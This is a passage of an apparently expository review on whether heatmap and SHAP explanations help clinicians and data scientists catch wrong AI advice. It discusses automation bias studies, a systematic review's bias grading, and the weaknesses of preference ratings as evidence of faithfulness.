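A picture can help people detect wrong advice only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and its heatmap looks plausible for 80% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. After seeing a plausible heatmap, a reader should raise the probability that the advice is right to

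0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 82%

After an implausible heatmap, the probability that the network's answer is right falls to 44%. But if heatmaps look plausible for 80% of right and wrong answers alike, the probability stays at 70% whether or not the heatmap looks plausible. A reader who becomes more confident after seeing a plausible heatmap is then making a mistake, even if the heatmap faithfully reflects the network.

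Researchers could measure how much information real heatmaps add by using a network's own mistakes and the heatmaps it produced for them. Each reader would see some cases with advice alone and others with advice and a heatmap, in random order. Heatmaps from unrelated cases would serve as a placebo, like the random bars. Such experiments are still scarce for mammography. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found few tests centred on readers.

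Heatmaps also make some errors easier to see than others. If an AI mistakes a rib for a lesion, a heatmap can direct the radiologist to the rib, and the radiologist can reject the advice, but if the AI overlooks a lesion, the heatmap may highlight nothing to check. This could explain why heatmaps seem to have reduced false alarms in the lung-lesion experiment without improving detection.

Reassuring advice can make people search less carefully and overlook disease. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less often and for less time. A heatmap that highlighted a harmless area could draw their attention even further from the cancer.

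Readers also need enough skill to recognise that a highlighted area is harmless. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI marked normal blood vessels as possible aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the marks.

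Explained advice may also help less skilled readers more. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment suggesting that physicians who are not imaging specialists may benefit most from it. In the mammogram experiment, heatmaps reduced the rate at which the least experienced radiologists followed altered advice from 41.7% to 20.0%. Among the most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six altered cases. Each group contained only two radiologists, so the difference may reflect the individuals more than their experience.

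Prinster and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only when its reported confidence was low, and other physicians only when it was high. The study also deliberately used less precise boxes when confidence was low. This may be because radiologists could use a rough box as a hint about where to look, while other physicians needed a more exact one.

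## Surveys, interviews and use at work

Doctors may like a heatmap even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical imaging. In 37 of them, the explanations were attribution charts such as Grad-CAM heatmaps or SHAP scores. Most of the studies report favourable opinions, but many never checked whether the charts changed what clinicians did.

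### How the review graded its studies

The studies were mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and 33 of the 51 had 10 or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues graded each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in the study distorted its result. They first used five criteria that depend on the type of study. Studies that met four or five were rated low risk, those that met three moderate risk, and those that met fewer high risk. They then adjusted for size, rating studies with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk and those with 10 to 19 as moderate risk. They call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

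They rated 31 studies as high risk, 13 as moderate and 8 as low. That makes 52, so at least one of the counts is wrong.

A study rated as having a low risk of bias may still be unable to show whether heatmaps help. The criteria cover how well researchers carried out the type of study they chose, so a large opinion survey can get the best grade, while a careful experiment with nine radiologists always gets the worst. The low-risk group includes a survey of 97 clinicians that measured only opinions. It also includes an experiment with 118 people who had no medical expertise, though the review counts them among its 861 "clinicians".

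In that experiment, people preferred counterfactual images (scans altered just enough to change the AI's answer) to heatmaps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues treat this result as the best evidence that explanations based on examples work better than heatmaps, but it doesn't show what doctors would prefer or whether they would make better diagnoses.

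### Favourable opinions and fewer tests of safety

The table shows the review's counts for studies that measured each outcome directly. They cover all types of explanation, not only heatmaps.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation understandable | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence increased | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
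| Diagnoses or other decisions improved | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Clinicians became less likely to accept wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The third row overstates how much explanations helped. It counts the experiment with neurosurgeons as positive, although adding heatmaps to the AI's advice made no significant difference. The count also gives a study with three clinicians the same weight as one with 97. Ud Din and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because the studies differed too much.

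Few studies tested safety. The two with positive results used explanations designed to make clinicians compare alternatives, such as evidence for and against a diagnosis. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians preferred SHAP to the other explanations in 58% of cases. Yet the review reports that clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time "even on deliberately misclassified cases". That figure covers all the explanation formats, so SHAP may have been no worse than the others, but the clinicians' preference for it doesn't show that they could use it to catch mistakes.

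*Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* (Babakov et al., 2025) describes similar weaknesses in studies where medical experts evaluate explanations. It reports that few of these studies test their results for statistical significance, which leads to overly optimistic conclusions. Many also leave out basic details, such as what the participants saw on screen and whether the researchers paid them.

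### What clinicians say about heatmaps

In one study, 97 clinicians rated explanations of an AI system for chest X-rays highly for understandability and trust. Ud Din and colleagues call these explanations Grad-CAM heatmaps in one place but list the study under SHAP and LIME in another, so it is unclear which kind the clinicians rated. In another survey, 31 clinical geneticists were satisfied with heatmaps and other explanations from a tool that looks for signs of genetic syndromes in photographs of faces.

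Ten radiologists found attribution maps for prostate scans hard to interpret, had little trust in them and saw no clinical use for them, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues found in *Evaluating explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* that medical professionals preferred Grad-CAM to LIME for its coherence and trusted it more, but had concerns about using it in a clinic. Such complaints are useful to designers, but they don't show whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model.

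For *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 clinicians about AI analyses of eye scans. A review by Ud Din and colleagues calls the clinicians ophthalmologists, but the group consisted of ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. According to the review, they often thought they understood the AI's outputs better than they did, and their actual comprehension varied considerably across six types of output.

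Wysocki and colleagues also examined how explanations affected trust. When the AI agreed with expert opinion, explanations increased trust. When the AI was wrong about a complex case, explanations rightly led experienced clinicians to trust it less, but less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. An average trust rating across all cases would have hidden this difference. The clinicians generally agreed that they didn't know enough about working with AI and wanted more training.

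### A heatmap in the emergency department

Only four of the 51 studies took place in live or near-live clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues emphasize one of these. They report that 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses, but the original paper describes something different.

In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) added a neural network to the X-ray software at two academic medical centres in Southern California during the first wave of the pandemic. The network estimated the probability of pneumonia at each pixel, and the software coloured the X-ray accordingly. This heatmap displayed the network's answer itself, unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, so the study provides little evidence about whether attribution heatmaps add anything to AI advice.

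It also didn't measure whether diagnoses changed. The researchers asked the physicians three short questions and collected answers for 202 X-rays.

- In 178 answers (88%), physicians agreed that the heatmap was easy to use in their normal work.
- In 41 (20%), they said that it had contributed to their medical decisions.
- In six of those 41, they said that it had contributed to the final diagnosis. More often, it had influenced treatment (12), the choice of tests (11) or how long the patient stayed in the department (11). Physicians could choose more than one of these.

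Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the heatmap, and some of those tests were positive. Others said the heatmap had revealed faint signs of disease they had missed. These cases suggest that the tool sometimes helped, but the study had no comparison group and did not check whether decisions improved overall. Answering was also optional, so physicians with strong opinions about the tool may be overrepresented.

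A contribution to six of 202 final diagnoses isn't necessarily a poor result, because even a very good tool will seldom change physicians' minds if they can already diagnose most patients correctly. But the gap between 88% and 20% shows that a rating for ease of use doesn't measure what physicians do.

The other live studies provide mixed evidence. One used Grad-CAM in grading narrowed neck arteries and reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres, but the review doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the AI's advice. In another, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal scans useful in about three quarters of cases. Those explanations pointed out anatomical landmarks and problems with image quality, so the result doesn't apply to attribution heatmaps.

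None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI or stopped looking at the explanations, and none measured whether patients fared better.

### Data scientists and the SHAP package

Data scientists have more reason than most clinicians to know how the charts work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use the SHAP software package and InterpretML's version of generalised additive models (GAMs) to find common problems in data and models. A GAM adds up a separate function for each feature, and each function can be displayed as a graph.

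According to a summary by Jude (2020), the researchers first held pilot interviews with six people to learn what problems data scientists commonly face. They then observed and questioned 11 data scientists as they used the tools, and surveyed another 197.

Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and the researchers conclude that data scientists misuse the tools and trust them too much. SHAP reduces a complicated model to a few numbers, so its charts can mislead readers by leaving something out. A GAM's graphs show the actual functions that the model adds up, but participants had trouble with these too, so even trained readers can evidently misunderstand a faithful chart.

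Data scientists use these charts to decide whether a model needs more work, so too much trust in them is a practical problem. Someone who sees a plausible feature at the top of a bar chart may stop checking the data for errors. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which both practitioners and ordinary users over-trusted such tools and misjudged the data or the model despite the extra information.

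### Asking people which heatmap they prefer

Researchers who invent a heatmap method often ask people to rate it, and were still doing so in several papers from 2026. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision for *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. For each of 20 images, the students saw plain gradient heatmaps for three networks. The first network was trained in the ordinary way. The second was trained adversarially, using images with small changes designed to fool the network. The third combined adversarial training with the paper's new method, which smooths the activations in an early layer.

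For each heatmap, the students rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5. They also chose the most comprehensible of the three heatmaps for the same image. The table shows these ratings alongside the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, one of the survey's two image collections.

| Training | Average trust | Chosen as most comprehensible | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on images altered to fool the network |
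|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 15% | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 27% | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.14 | 58% | 80.8% | 53.9% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the network that was most accurate on ordinary images. Anyone who used these ratings to choose a network for such images would pick one that makes about twice as many mistakes. That choice would make sense if someone might tamper with the images, but the students couldn't have learned that from the heatmaps. They were rating single classifications, so their higher trust in a less accurate network may have been justified for the images they saw.

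The students' comments suggest they were judging how the heatmaps looked. They called the ordinary network's heatmaps "too noisy", and one praised a heatmap from the smoothed network because it "better matches the object". Their ratings could not show whether the heatmaps were faithful, which Bhusal and colleagues tested separately by removing the highest-scoring pixels. On CIFAR-10, the gradient heatmaps scored 0.20 for the ordinary network and 0.24 for the smoothed one, where higher is better. This is evidence that the smoothed network's heatmaps are at least as faithful as the ordinary network's.

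*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) presents a method that computes SHAP scores for shapes found in the image instead of pixels or super-pixels. The paper reports a study with 43 participants that used two tasks. In the first, people saw only the part of a photograph that a heatmap had marked as most important and had to guess the object. In the second, they saw the whole photograph with its correct label and chose the heatmap that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation".

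People preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of choices and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, but they did not recognise objects more accurately with MorphoSHAP. They guessed the object correctly 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only about 200 to 250 guesses per method.

Neither task tests faithfulness, since a heatmap that only outlined the main object would do well on both. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by adding and removing parts of the image.

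In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, specialists rated heatmaps of eye scans for clinical plausibility and gave the highest ratings to TRAST, a method introduced in the same paper. Specialists judge medical relevance better than students do, but they are no better at judging whether a heatmap is faithful to the network.

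### What ratings can and cannot establish

Preference ratings can favour the less faithful method. Suppose a network recognises horses by the animal in 90 photographs and by a source tag in another 10. Method A highlights whatever the network used, while method B always highlights the horse. The two look alike on the first 90 photographs, so people split their votes evenly, but on the last 10 they choose B because a heatmap over a tag looks like a mistake. B wins by 55% to 45%, and its entire lead comes from the photographs where it misrepresents what the network used, which are also the ones a developer most needs to see.

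Ratings are good evidence about what people can judge for themselves, such as whether a heatmap is too cluttered to read, whether it fits into their work and whether they are willing to use it. They can also show that a chart is unusable before anyone runs an expensive trial.

Like accuracy, trust is more informative if researchers measure it separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose doctors using one chart give an average trust rating of 4.2 when the AI is right and 4.0 when it is wrong, while doctors using another give 3.8 and 2.4. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the first chart has the higher overall average, 4.16 against 3.52. But the second does much more to help doctors tell good advice from bad. The interviews by Wysocki and colleagues came close to this comparison by including cases where the AI was wrong. Bhusal and colleagues could make the comparison with their existing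 question by reporting trust separately for images the network misclassified.
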